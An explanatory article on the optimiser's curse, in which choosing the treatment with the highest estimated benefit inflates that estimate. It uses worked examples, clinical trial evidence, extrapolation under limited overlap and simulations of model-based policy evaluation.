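# The optimiser's curse and extrapolation when treatments are chosen by highest estimated benefit

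## How estimated benefit becomes a treatment recommendation

The optimiser's curse is a statistical effect that occurs when people choose between options using imperfect estimates. The option with the highest estimate is worth less, on average, than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased (right on average). This happens in medicine when analysts fit a model to the records of past patients, use it to predict how a new patient would fare under each available treatment, and recommend the treatment with the best prediction. A treatment can rank first because it suits the patient or because the model overestimates its benefit. Large errors are more likely when few similar patients have received the treatment, since the model then has to extrapolate from less similar patients.

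### Potential outcomes and policies

When patients in hospital with acute heart failure begin to lose kidney function, doctors disagree about how much diuretic to give. Diuretics relieve the congestion but can leave the organs short of blood. *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations* (Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues, 2025) describes this decision in the standard vocabulary of causal inference. Each patient has a potential outcome for every treatment, which is the outcome that would follow if the patient received it. With two treatments, these are Y(1) and Y(0), and the individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this effect, because each patient receives only one of the treatments and the record holds only the outcome that followed.

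The average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the mean difference across a whole population, and a randomised trial estimates it by comparing two groups. The conditional average treatment effect, τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the average effect among patients who share the recorded characteristics x. Most papers on "individualised" effects are about this quantity. With dozens of characteristics in the record, x is usually unique to one patient, so the estimate always relies on data from patients who are similar but not identical.

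A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each patient based on recorded characteristics. Its policy value is the average outcome if everyone in the population received the treatment it assigns, V(π) = E[Y(π(X))]. Regret is the value of the best available choice minus the value of the choice made. The behaviour policy is the pattern by which clinicians actually assigned the treatments in the records. It is measured by the propensity, which is the probability that a patient with given characteristics received a given treatment. Investigators set the propensity in a trial, often at one half, but analysts have to estimate it in hospital records.

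Learning from records requires overlap, also called positivity: every type of patient must have had a non-trivial probability of receiving each treatment under consideration. Clear clinical guidelines tend to reduce overlap. If nearly all patients of a certain type get the recommended treatment, the records contain almost no information about the alternative. Gutman and colleagues therefore advise building recommendation systems for decisions that guidelines don't cover or address only vaguely.

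Analysts also have to assume that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors reserved a drug for patients who looked sicker in ways nobody recorded, the drug will look worse than it is. No test on the data can rule out this bias, and adding patients does not remove it. The optimiser's curse is a separate problem that arises even in a perfectly randomised trial.

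### The plug-in rule

Analysts usually start by fitting an outcome model, which predicts the outcome from a patient's characteristics and treatment. They then use it to predict a new patient's outcome under each treatment and recommend the treatment with the highest prediction. With two treatments, this means treating whenever the estimated treatment effect, τ(x), is above zero. When there are several decisions in sequence, the prediction must also account for later treatment and is called a Q-value. A plug-in rule is any rule that picks the treatment with the highest point estimate and ignores how uncertain the estimate is. Such rules remain standard, and *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026) lists a family of "indirect" methods that model outcomes and then derive the treatment rule "by plug-in optimization".

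An invented example with 200 patients and two drugs will serve for the rest of this section.

| Patients | Took drug A | Recovered on A | Took drug B | Recovered on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 younger | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| 100 older | 90 | 27 (30%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |

The simplest outcome model consists of the percentages in the table. With these, the plug-in rule recommends drug B to everyone, because 70% is higher than 50% and 40% is higher than 30%. The rule makes no adjustment for the 40% figure being based on ten people. If two fewer of those ten had recovered, the figure would be 20%, and the rule would recommend drug A to every older patient.

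Analysts can also apply the idea to whole policies. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2015), in *Who should be treated?*, call their version empirical welfare maximisation. The analyst first fixes a class of admissible policies, for instance all rules that treat a patient when a weighted score of a few characteristics passes some threshold, then estimates the value of every policy in the class from the data and adopts the one with the highest estimate. They keep the name "plug-in" for the patient-by-patient version, but both methods select the highest point estimate, whatever its uncertainty.

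Restricting the class of policies can be a practical necessity, since law, ethics or a budget may rule out complicated rules. It also leaves less room for fitting noise. Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that if the class is simple enough, outcomes are bounded, and the propensity is known and stays a fixed distance from zero and one, then expected regret relative to the best policy in the class shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of patients. No other method can guarantee a faster rate across all such populations. The theorem does not guarantee that the chosen policy's estimated value is accurate, so the paper offers a separate inference procedure for that value.

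### Two ways to estimate what a policy is worth

Suppose the hospital wants to know what share of patients would recover if everyone took drug B. Under the behaviour policy, 85 of the 200 patients recovered, or 42.5%. But 170 of the 200 took drug A, so their outcomes on drug B are missing.

A model-based estimate fills the missing outcomes in. It gives each patient the predicted outcome under the treatment that the policy assigns and takes the average:

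V̂ = (1/n) Σ m̂(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)),

where m̂ is the outcome model. With the percentages from the table, 100 younger patients at 70% and 100 older ones at 40% make 55%.

Inverse propensity weighting predicts nothing. It counts only the patients whose actual treatment matched the policy and lets each of them stand in for others like them:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ 1{tᵢ = π(xᵢ)} · yᵢ / ê(tᵢ | xᵢ),

where ê is the propensity of the treatment that the patient received. Here 30 patients match. A younger patient had a 0.2 chance of getting drug B, so each recovery among them counts five times. An older patient had a 0.1 chance, so each recovery counts ten times. That gives 14 × 5 + 4 × 10 = 110 recoveries per 200 patients, again 55%.

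The two answers agree only because the model was a plain table of averages, whereas models used in practice make simplifying assumptions. An analyst who distrusts an estimate based on only ten older patients might assume that drug B adds the same 20 points at every age, which gives an estimated recovery rate of 50% for older patients and 60% for the policy. If the assumption is false, collecting more records will not remove the error. Inverse propensity weighting doesn't need this assumption, but its estimate here depends on very few people. One more recovery among the ten older patients would raise it from 55% to 60%.

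Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) describe the same trade-off in general terms in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. Analysts usually fit the outcome model without knowing which policy they will later evaluate, so it may be accurate for common treatments and poor for the ones the new policy favours. Weighting has less bias but much more variance, and the variance grows as propensities shrink. Their doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the weighted errors observed among patients whose treatment matched the new policy. It is unbiased if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right, though they concede that in practice often neither is.

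### Held-out data

All these estimates overstate a policy's value if they use the same records that produced it, because the policy is already fitted to chance patterns in those records. *Policy Learning I*, a tutorial chapter with worked code, gives the usual precaution, which is to split the data, learn the policy on one part and estimate its value on the other. Analysts set aside this second part, called the held-out data, before any fitting.

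In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) used data from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomised 19,435 patients to aspirin or no aspirin. They fitted 17 methods to two thirds of the usable records and tested them on the remaining third. One of their measures is the chance that, of two matched pairs of patients, the pair with the larger observed effect also has the larger predicted effect, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. One method, which fits a separate random forest to each arm of the trial, scored 0.972 on its training data and 0.491 on the held-out data. Across all 17 methods, the held-out scores ranged from 0.491 to 0.524. There may have been little to find, because aspirin may work about equally well for most stroke patients, but this could not be seen from the training scores.

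### A current case: corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy

IgA nephropathy is an inflammatory kidney disease and a leading cause of kidney failure. Corticosteroids help some patients, but their side effects can be life-threatening, and trials have given conflicting results on whether they work on average. In *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, Hölscher, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) tried to find out who benefits. They collected data on 1,022 patients from eight cohorts in Europe, North America and Asia, fitted a model on 464 and kept 558 for validation. The model's inputs were clinical measurements, pathologists' scores and automated measurements of biopsy images. The outcome was time free of progression within five years of the biopsy, with progression defined as kidney failure or a lasting loss of at least half of kidney function.

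The X-learner extends the plug-in recipe. It fits one outcome model to treated patients and another to untreated patients, then uses each model to estimate the missing outcomes of patients in the other group. It then fits two models of the treatment effect to the differences between observed and estimated outcomes, and averages their predictions with weights that depend on the propensity.

Hölscher and colleagues ranked the patients by predicted benefit, divided the ranking into thirds, and recommended steroids only to the top third. This rule is stricter than treating everyone with a predicted benefit above zero. In the validation cohort, steroids were associated with 0.43 more progression-free years in the top third (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.73). In the other two thirds combined, the difference was −0.005 years (−0.3 to 0.22). The team estimated that following the recommendations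 would have cut steroid use in that cohort by 60.7%. Overlap between treated and untreated patients looked good, as no patient's estimated probability of receiving steroids was below 0.1 or above 0.9.

The validation partly supports the ranking. On a version of the concordance measure that Chen and colleagues used, the model scored 0.60 (interval 0.53 to 0.67), so it sorts patients better than chance, but not by much. The gain in the top third fell from 0.63 years in the derivation cohort to 0.43 in the validation cohort. One would expect such a drop if part of the original figure was luck, but the intervals overlap and the cohorts differed in disease activity. Only 49 of the 558 validation patients progressed, and only 112 had taken steroids. Some validation patients came from the same European network as most of the derivation patients, though from different centres. The comparison is retrospective,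 and no doctor has yet treated anyone on the model's advice. Hölscher and colleagues call their findings exploratory and ask for randomised trials.

### Too high a figure, or the wrong treatment?

It is easy to confuse two questions about any such system: whether the benefit it reports is too high, and whether it chooses the wrong treatment.

Suppose the table for the 200 patients is accurate except for older patients on drug B, whose true recovery rate is 35% rather than 40%. "Drug B for everyone" then has a recovery rate of 52.5%, not the reported 55%. Regret is zero because drug B is still better for older patients. If their true rate on drug B is instead 25%, the policy's recovery rate is 47.5%, 7.5 points below the reported rate. The choice is now also wrong, with a regret of 2.5 points, because giving drug B to younger patients and drug A to older patients would achieve 50%.

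*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) argues, with examples mostly from advertising, that an estimation error matters to a decision only if it reverses the order of the options. A less accurate model can therefore lead to better decisions than a more accurate one. For example, if a treatment truly adds one month of life, a prediction of four months gained would lead doctors to give it, while a prediction of half a month lost would lead them to withhold it, even though the second prediction is closer to the truth.

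In the kidney study, the predictions were too high for the third of patients with the lowest predicted benefit. This error is harmless under the top-third rule because those patients don't get steroids anyway. Under a rule that treats everyone with a predicted benefit above zero, it could lead to patients taking a dangerous drug without benefit. Corrections can also miss one of the two problems. Subtracting the same amount from every treatment's estimate may correct an inflated figure, but it will not change any recommendation.

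## Why the treatment that looks best tends to be overestimated

The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect and proved it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wanted to explain why the projects analysts recommend tend to turn out worse than forecast, even when nobody has slanted the forecasts. Their theorem applies to any set of options, including drugs.

### The proof

Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the true benefits of n drugs, and V₁, …, Vₙ the estimates. Each estimate is unbiased: over many repeats of the study, it would average out at the drug's true benefit. Let c be the chosen drug, the one with the highest estimate, and let b be the drug with the highest true benefit. Smith and Winkler call the chosen drug's estimate minus its true benefit, V_c − μ_c, the disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out the argument as two inequalities:

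V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The first holds because drug b is truly the best, so μ_b is at least as large as μ_c. The second holds because drug c has the highest estimate, so V_c is at least as large as V_b.

The last step is to average over all the repeats of the study. Drug b is the same drug in every repeat, since its identity depends on the true benefits and not on the data. Its estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side can't average less than that:

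E[V_c − μ_c] ≥ 0.

Drug c, the one with the highest estimate, may be a different drug in each repeat, so its estimate can be too high on average even when each drug's estimate is unbiased. The estimate for a particular drug is right on average over all repeats, including those in which another drug is chosen. It tends to be higher than usual in the repeats in which that drug is chosen, and those are the only repeats in which anyone acts on it.

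The proof assumes that the estimates are unbiased, so errors from a wrong model are additional. The estimation errors need not follow a bell curve, be independent of each other or be similar in size. The result holds on average, so the winning estimate in any one study may be too low.

The average disappointment is zero only in special cases. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest estimate equals the best true value on average only if every truly best option is certain to have the top estimate. A study would have to identify the best drug every time or, if two drugs were equally good, give both the same top estimate every time.

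### How large the error is

The size of the overestimate depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Smith and Winkler's first example has three options that are all truly worth zero. Their estimates are independent and normally distributed (on a bell curve), with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so with three equally good drugs, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average.

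The error grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. For equally good options, it is 0.56 standard errors with two, 1.03 with four, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Equally good options are an extreme case. Smith and Winkler also spaced the three true values evenly, at −Δ, 0 and Δ, and kept the standard error at 1. The disappointment figures for this case in their 2006 paper are wrong because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Ben-Haim's lecture notes still reproduce the faulty table.

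| Separation Δ, in standard errors | Disappointment as printed in 2006 | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

According to the corrected figures, nearly two thirds of the overestimation remains when the options are one standard error apart, whereas the printed figures imply that it has mostly gone by then.

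Choosing the highest estimate leads to less overestimation when the estimates share the same errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each as likely to be too high as too low, by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst will choose it. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. Similarly, when a trial compares several drugs with one placebo group, a placebo group that does badly by chance makes every drug look better by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which drug looks best.

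A policy involves a choice of treatment for each type of patient. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, covers the case where patients fall into groups and the analyst picks the better-looking of two treatments in each group. The errors don't cancel across groups, because the selection favours overestimates in every group. Suppose the two treatments are equally good in every group and each estimated recovery rate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The higher estimate in each group is then too high by 0.56 × 4, or about 2.3 points on average, and so is the estimated value of the whole policy. Averaging over a hundred groups makes that value more stable but doesn't reduce its bias. Splitting the patients into finer groups increases the bias, since each estimate then relies on fewer people.

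### A thinly studied drug among well-studied ones

So far we have assumed that every estimate is equally precise. In clinical records, some treatments are common and others rare, and the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients. A drug with 40 recorded patients has about five times the standard error of a drug with 1,000.

Suppose two drugs have the same true benefit, but the estimate for one has a standard error of 1 and the estimate for the other has a standard error of 5. If the errors are independent and normal, each drug has the higher estimate half the time. The higher estimate is too high by 0.16 on average when it belongs to the well-studied drug, and by 3.9 when it belongs to the thinly studied one. These overestimates differ by a factor of 25, the ratio of the squared standard errors, although the standard errors themselves differ only by a factor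 of 5.

Now suppose the thinly studied drug is actually worse. Drugs A and B each have a true benefit of 5 extra recoveries per 100 patients and a standard error of 1. Drug C has a true benefit of 3 and a standard error of 5. The figures below are calculated from these invented values using a normal approximation.

The higher of the two estimates for A and B averages 5.56, with a standard deviation of 0.83. Drug C has to beat that. The gap between C's estimate and the better of the other two averages 3 − 5.56 = −2.56, and its standard deviation is √(5² + 0.83²) = 5.07. A normal variable with that mean and spread is above zero 31% of the time. Drug C's average estimate on those occasions is

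3 + (25 / 5.07) × 1.15 ≈ 8.7,

where 1.15 is the height of the standard normal curve at 0.51 (2.56 divided by 5.07) divided by the area beyond that point.

| Winner | How often | Average estimate | Average true benefit | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 69% | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 31% | 8.7 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| All cases | 100% | 6.6 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

Drug C, the worst of the three, has the highest estimated benefit almost a third of the time, and in those cases the estimate is nearly three times the true benefit. These cases account for about four fifths of the total overestimation. If investigators had studied drug C as thoroughly as the other two, it would rank first only about 2% of the time.

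Van Hasselt cites a 1985 result by Aven that, on average, the highest of n independent, unbiased estimates exceeds the best true value by at most √((n − 1)/n × the sum of the squared standard errors). For the three drugs this limit is 4.2, well above the calculated excess of 1.6, so it is too loose to serve as a correction. The limit is large mainly because drug C's estimate is imprecise. Its squared standard error makes up 25 of the 27 units in the sum.

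### Inflated values and wrong choices

As the example of the 200 patients showed, an inflated estimate does not necessarily lead to a wrong choice. If all the drugs have the same true benefit, it cannot, because every choice is equally good.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the inflated value to the cost of a wrong choice with a simple identity. The disappointment equals the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the value of the truly best option, plus the regret:

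V_c − μ_c = (V_c − μ_b) + (μ_b − μ_c).

In the three-drug example, the chosen drug's benefit is overestimated by 2.17 on average. Only 0.61 of this is a loss to patients, because 31% of the time they get a drug with a benefit of 3 when they could have had one with a benefit of 5. The other 1.56 is the average amount by which the estimate exceeds the benefit of even the best available drug.

The identity also helps explain Smith and Winkler's correction. At a separation of one standard error, the disappointment of 0.54 consists of an excess of 0.22 over the best option and a regret of 0.32. The figure printed in 2006 matches the excess alone, as if the simulation had compared the winning estimate with the best option rather than with the chosen one. The same calculation gives an average regret of zero when the options are equal, 0.27 at a separation of 0.4 and 0.16 at a separation of 2. Inflation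 is therefore greatest when the options are identical, while patients lose most when the options differ enough to matter but are too similar to distinguish using the data.

Overestimating a benefit can do harm even when the treatments are ranked correctly. Berman and colleagues point out that decision-makers often need to know the size of the benefit to judge whether it justifies the cost of switching. Suppose a drug's side effects are worth accepting only if it brings at least 5.5 extra recoveries per 100 patients. The true benefits of drugs A and B are both below that threshold, but the higher of their two estimates averages 5.56.

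The plug-in rule can overestimate the chosen treatment's benefit and still be a good way to choose. Berman and colleagues simulated trials with two equally large arms and 20 to 100 patients in total. They recommended the uncorrected plug-in rule for keeping regret low whenever the arms truly differed, because it uses all the data to pick the winner. When estimates are equally precise, they differ only in size. When their precision differs, a larger estimate can be weaker evidence. For example, an estimate of 8.7 with a standard error of 5 is weaker evidence than an estimate of 5.6 with a standard error of 1. Smith and Winkler's Bayesian adjustment accounts for this difference in precision. Ignoring thinly studied drugs would avoid all regret in the example, but only because drug C's true benefit was set at 3. If it were 8, ignoring the drug would mean 3 fewer recoveries per 100 patients.

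### Exaggerated effects in clinical trials

In real studies the true benefit is unknown, so nobody can measure the overestimate directly. With enough trials, statisticians can estimate how large it tends to be. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2021), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, collected the main efficacy result of 23,551 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews.

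Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn divided each trial's estimated effect by its standard error to get a z-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its z-value is above 1.96 or below -1.96. Each z-value is the true effect divided by the standard error, plus random noise with a known distribution. The researchers fitted a curve to the z-values and mathematically removed the noise to estimate how the true effects are distributed.

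Most of these effects were small compared with the noise, with a median of 0.83 standard errors. The median power, meaning the chance that a trial would find a significant result given the treatment's actual effect, was only 13%. Investigators usually plan for 80% or 90% power assuming the effect they hope to find, but treatments often achieve less.

An estimate that is just significant overestimates the true effect by a median factor of about 1.7. For a trial that has the median power of 13% and reaches significance, the expected factor is about 3. The first figure is lower because many just-significant results come from trials with higher power. Both figures depend on the fitted distribution, and the Cochrane trials are not a random sample of all trials. The database is probably also affected by publication bias, in which case the real exaggeration is greater.

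*A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, a later analysis of the same trials by van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, separates the size of an effect from its direction. Among results with a P value between 0.01 and 0.05, half overestimated the effect by at least 56% and a quarter by at least 181%, but 95% had the direction right. So when choosing between a treatment and its control, the option that looked better usually was better, but by less than the trial suggested.

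### Selection by significance and selection by maximum

Both kinds of selection favour estimates with lucky errors, and statisticians call both the "winner's curse". A significance test compares one estimate with a multiple of its own standard error, so a noisier estimate has to be larger to pass. The plug-in rule instead compares estimates with each other, without requiring noisier ones to be larger.

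In the three-drug example, drug C would need an estimate of at least 9.8 to be significant, which it reaches only about 9% of the time. So in roughly seven out of ten cases where C has the highest estimate, the plug-in rule recommends a drug whose benefit is not significantly different from zero. Requiring significance would prevent those recommendations, but C's estimates in the remaining cases would be more inflated, averaging about 12 for a true benefit of 3. Drugs A and B nearly always pass the significance test, so the test hardly biases their estimates, but choosing the higher of the two still adds a bias of 0.56.

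Nearly all the Cochrane trials compare a treatment with a control, so the factor of 1.7 can't be applied to a system that picks the best of several drugs. But the trials' low power is still a concern for such a system, because selection inflates estimates most when treatments are hard to tell apart. If a treatment and its control typically differ by less than one standard error in a trial, several active treatments may well be just as hard to distinguish.

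Trials that drop some arms partway through are closer to choosing the treatment with the highest estimate. In "drop-the-loser" designs, investigators rank the treatments at an interim analysis and continue with the leaders. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* explains that, on average, the data overestimate the effects of treatments that continue and underestimate the effects of those that investigators drop. In simulations in *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials with early stopping*, the bias of the uncorrected estimate grew with the number of experimental treatments, as Smith and Winkler's figures suggest it would.

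Other designs keep every arm that clears a threshold. *A multi-arm multi-stage clinical trial design for binary outcomes* gives figures for hypothetical tuberculosis treatments, measuring each effect as the difference from control in patients' culture results at eight weeks. Under a strict threshold, a treatment with a true effect of 13 percentage points continued 90% of the time, and its final estimate was too high by half a point. A treatment truly 5 points worse than control continued only 6% of the time, but when it did, its final estimate averaged 0.9 points better than control.

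## Extrapolation to patients who rarely received the treatment

The overestimates described so far come from chance and shrink as the data include more patients on each treatment. Extrapolation error can persist however large the dataset is. When few patients of a certain type received a treatment, the prediction for that type depends largely on the shape of the model, such as a straight line fitted to the doses other patients took. These predictions will be too high for some combinations of patient and treatment and too low for others, and a rule that picks the highest prediction favours the ones that are too high.

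### Why some patients rarely receive a treatment

Doctors avoid giving NSAIDs, painkillers such as ibuprofen, to patients with heart failure. The records may therefore contain no heart failure patients who took them, as *Add-On Regimes and Their Relevance for Quantifying the Effects of Opioid-Sparing Treatments* (2025) points out. Guidelines create similar gaps. Under the stroke guidelines described in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, and those without a blockage in a large vessel are not eligible for mechanical clot removal.

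Doctors and patients can also make the same choice so consistently that the records contain almost no examples of the alternative. *Propensity score weighting under limited overlap and model misspecification* (2020) mentions frail, elderly patients, whom surgeons seldom consider for open-heart valve replacement, and younger women with fibroids who decline a hysterectomy because they hope to have children. According to the paper, the evidence for such decisions is apparently already strong, so doctors have less need of an estimate. However, a system that ranks every treatment for every patient will still produce estimates for these patients.

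Local treatment habits have a similar effect. If a hospital gives all its pneumonia patients the same antibiotic, any estimate of how they would do on another drug has to come from other hospitals, whose patients and care may differ.

Other gaps arise by chance, mostly among rare types of patient. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (2021) gives the example of a sample in which no man aged 35 to 45 received a treatment, although men of that age sometimes do. According to the paper, such gaps are likely in clinical data with many recorded characteristics. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 types of patient, and twenty define more than a million. Analysts add characteristics to account for more of the reasons behind doctors' choices, but each addition leaves fewer comparable patients. Combinations of drugs can create more gaps.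 If doctors usually raise the doses of two drugs together, a policy that raises only one creates a combination that hardly anyone received. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) describes this problem for treatments with several components.

More records will eventually fill gaps that arise by chance, but a gap where doctors never give the treatment remains "even with an infinite sample size" (*Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies*, 2023). Predictions in such gaps are also likely to be too favourable to the treatment. A model trained on NSAID users without heart failure may predict the same pain relief, and no extra harm, for patients with heart failure. The records contain no cases that contradict this prediction, because doctors expected the harm and withheld the drug.

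### A straight line fitted to a peaked response

A model can look accurate and still be badly wrong about the treatment it favours. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show this with a simple example. The dose t runs from 0 to 1. The benefit rises steadily from zero to a peak of y_max at dose t₀, then falls steadily back to zero at the highest dose:

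f(t) = y_max · t / t₀ up to the peak, and f(t) = y_max · (1 − t) / (1 − t₀) beyond it.

Patients receive doses at random, with every dose equally likely. The outcomes have no noise and the number of patients is unlimited, so chance plays no part. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin, βt, by least squares. Its slope is

β = E[t · f(t)] / E[t²] = [(1 + t₀) · y_max / 6] / (1/3) = (1 + t₀) · y_max / 2.

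Because the slope is positive, the plug-in rule picks the highest dose, t = 1. The predicted benefit at that dose equals the slope, but the true benefit is zero.

Suppose the peak is 100 points and lies at t₀ = 0.9. The slope is then 95.

| Dose | True benefit | Predicted benefit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33.3 | 28.5 | −4.8 |
| 0.6 | 66.7 | 57.0 | −9.7 |
| 0.9 | 100.0 | 85.5 | −14.5 |
| 0.95 | 50.0 | 90.3 | +40.3 |
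| 1.0 | 0.0 | 95.0 | +95.0 |

The line is too low for every dose up to about 0.91 and too high above that. Averaged over all patients, it is 2.5 points too low, but the rule picks the dose where the line overestimates the most.

The average error stays small because few patients took the doses where the line goes wrong. If ε = 1 − t₀ is the share of patients above the peak, the mean squared error is ε(4 − ε)/12 in units of y_max². At t₀ = 0.9, the typical error is 18 points. With the peak at 0.99, the typical error is 6 points and the line accounts for 96% of the variation in outcomes, but it predicts a benefit of 99.5 points at a dose that has no benefit.

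The inflated prediction of 95 would look plausible, because it is slightly below the 100 points that the best dose really achieves. Patients lose all of those 100 points because the rule gives them a dose past the peak.

An analyst who plotted the data would notice the problem at t₀ = 0.9, because one patient in ten took a dose above the peak. Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice and say they needed it only because the example has a single variable. A model with dozens of patient characteristics can be wrong about many rare combinations that nobody would think to plot.

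### A correct model with a penalty

A more flexible model could follow the curve, but flexible models also fit noise, so analysts usually regularise them, for instance by penalising large coefficients. In their second example, Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation can itself produce inflated values, even when the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship.

They describe the example in terms of two places where refugees might settle, but it works equally well with two drugs. Each patient has a health score x, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The outcome is b·x plus noise, whichever drug the patient takes. Every policy therefore has the same value, zero. Nearly everyone in the data took drug B (t = 1) and a few took drug A (t = 0). The model is

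predicted outcome = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx,

and the true coefficients are 0, b and 0.

For patients on drug B, x and tx are the same number, so we can learn only the sum of β₂ and β₃, which is b, from their records. Data from patients on drug A could help determine how to divide b between the two coefficients, but there are too few of these patients to have much effect on the fit compared with the penalty. This example uses ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared coefficients. That sum is b² if one coefficient takes all of b and b²/2 if the two share it equally, so the fitted model splits b roughly equally.

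The predictions for drug B are still right, at b·x. Those for drug A are b·x/2, which is halfway to the average patient's outcome. With b = 10, a patient whose score is one standard deviation below average has a predicted outcome of −10 on drug B and −5 on drug A, although the truth is −10 on both. The plug-in rule gives drug A to everyone with a below-average score and drug B to everyone else. The model-based value of this policy is

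b/√(2π) − b/(2√(2π)) = b/(2√(2π)) ≈ 0.20b,

or 2 points when b = 10. Half of all patients would switch to a drug that almost nobody had taken, for a gain that does not exist.

The exactly equal split is a limiting case. If 2% of patients took drug A, the same calculation for a very large sample gives a false gain of 0.17b with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 0.10b with a weight of 0.01. The result also depends on how the analyst codes the drugs. If drug A were coded as 1 and drug B as 0, the penalty would pull the difference between the drugs towards zero, and the false gain would almost vanish. The example therefore proves that a correct model can produce this bias, but is little guide to its usual size.

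Unlike the straight line's error, this one eventually disappears if the share of patients on drug A stays fixed and the analyst weakens the penalty as records accumulate. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this, but in their theorem the bias persists because drug A becomes rarer as the dataset grows.

### Why the usual checks miss the error

Let m̂(x, t) be the predicted outcome and m(x, t) the true average outcome. If the analyst evaluates a fixed policy π with a model, the estimated value is wrong on average by

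E[m̂(X, π(X)) − m(X, π(X))].

This is the model's error averaged over the treatments that the new policy would assign. Accuracy tests average the error over the treatments that doctors gave, so a model can pass these tests and still give a wrong estimate for the new policy.

Calibration has the same weakness. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients with a predicted recovery rate of 30% recover. In the ridge example, almost all the patients with any given predicted rate took drug B, for which the predictions are right, so a calibration plot would look good despite the errors for drug A.

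Random assignment removes the bias that arises when doctors choose treatments for unrecorded reasons. Even with random assignment, a linear model won't fit a curved relationship, and relatively few patients will receive a drug that is rarely assigned. Both of Bastani and colleagues' examples assume random assignment.

Sample splitting here means choosing the policy with one model and evaluating it with a second model trained on different patients. This removes the optimiser's curse in its original form, because the second model's chance errors are independent of the choice. But the two models can share a systematic error. In the dose example, each half of the data gives the same line with a slope of 95. In the ridge example, both models divide b in about the same way, so the second reproduces the first model's false gain.

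When the propensities are known, inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust estimator avoid such errors by using the actual outcomes of held-out patients. However, both are imprecise if few of those patients received the recommended treatments. Bastani and colleagues argue that medium-sized datasets are the worst, because they have enough records to train a model that passes the usual tests but too few to check its policy by weighting.

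Researchers nevertheless rely heavily on models for evaluation. Bastani and colleagues searched ten years of *Management Science*, a leading journal in operations research, for papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise decisions and reported an improvement. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 875 papers, and the team then read 111 in full. Of the 55 that qualified, 53 evaluated their policy with a model, and 35 of those used the same model that had produced the policy. Sixteen of the 53 were about healthcare. The most common defence of the model, given in 25 papers, was its accuracy. Only nine papers gave a confidence interval for the improvement, and none of these intervals accounted for the optimisation. The survey covered only one journal, and it didn't re-estimate any of the gains, so it doesn't show how many were real.

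### A simulation in which no policy can help

In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues published an algorithm for placing refugees. It predicts each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then assigns people to the available places to maximise predicted employment. This is a plug-in rule with capacity limits. Stanford University's *Using machine learning to help refugees succeed* reports projected employment gains of roughly 40% in the United States and 75% in Switzerland. Bansak and colleagues calculated these gains with the same models that chose the placements.

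To test this kind of evaluation, Bastani and colleagues generated artificial refugees who resembled those in the American data. A refugee's chance of employment was the average of two numbers, one depending only on the refugee and the other only on the location, so moving from one location to another changed every refugee's chance by the same amount. Because each location took a fixed number of people, every way of assigning the refugees to locations had the same expected employment rate.

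Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned 33,000 simulated refugees to 43 locations, trained models on the data, and used the models to place 1,000 new refugees. They repeated the placement 250 times. The model-based evaluation showed employment gains of around 60% with gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study. It also showed smaller false gains with a penalised regression and with a random forest designed to reduce bias. The researchers warn against ranking the models on this basis because the order changed in other versions of the simulation.

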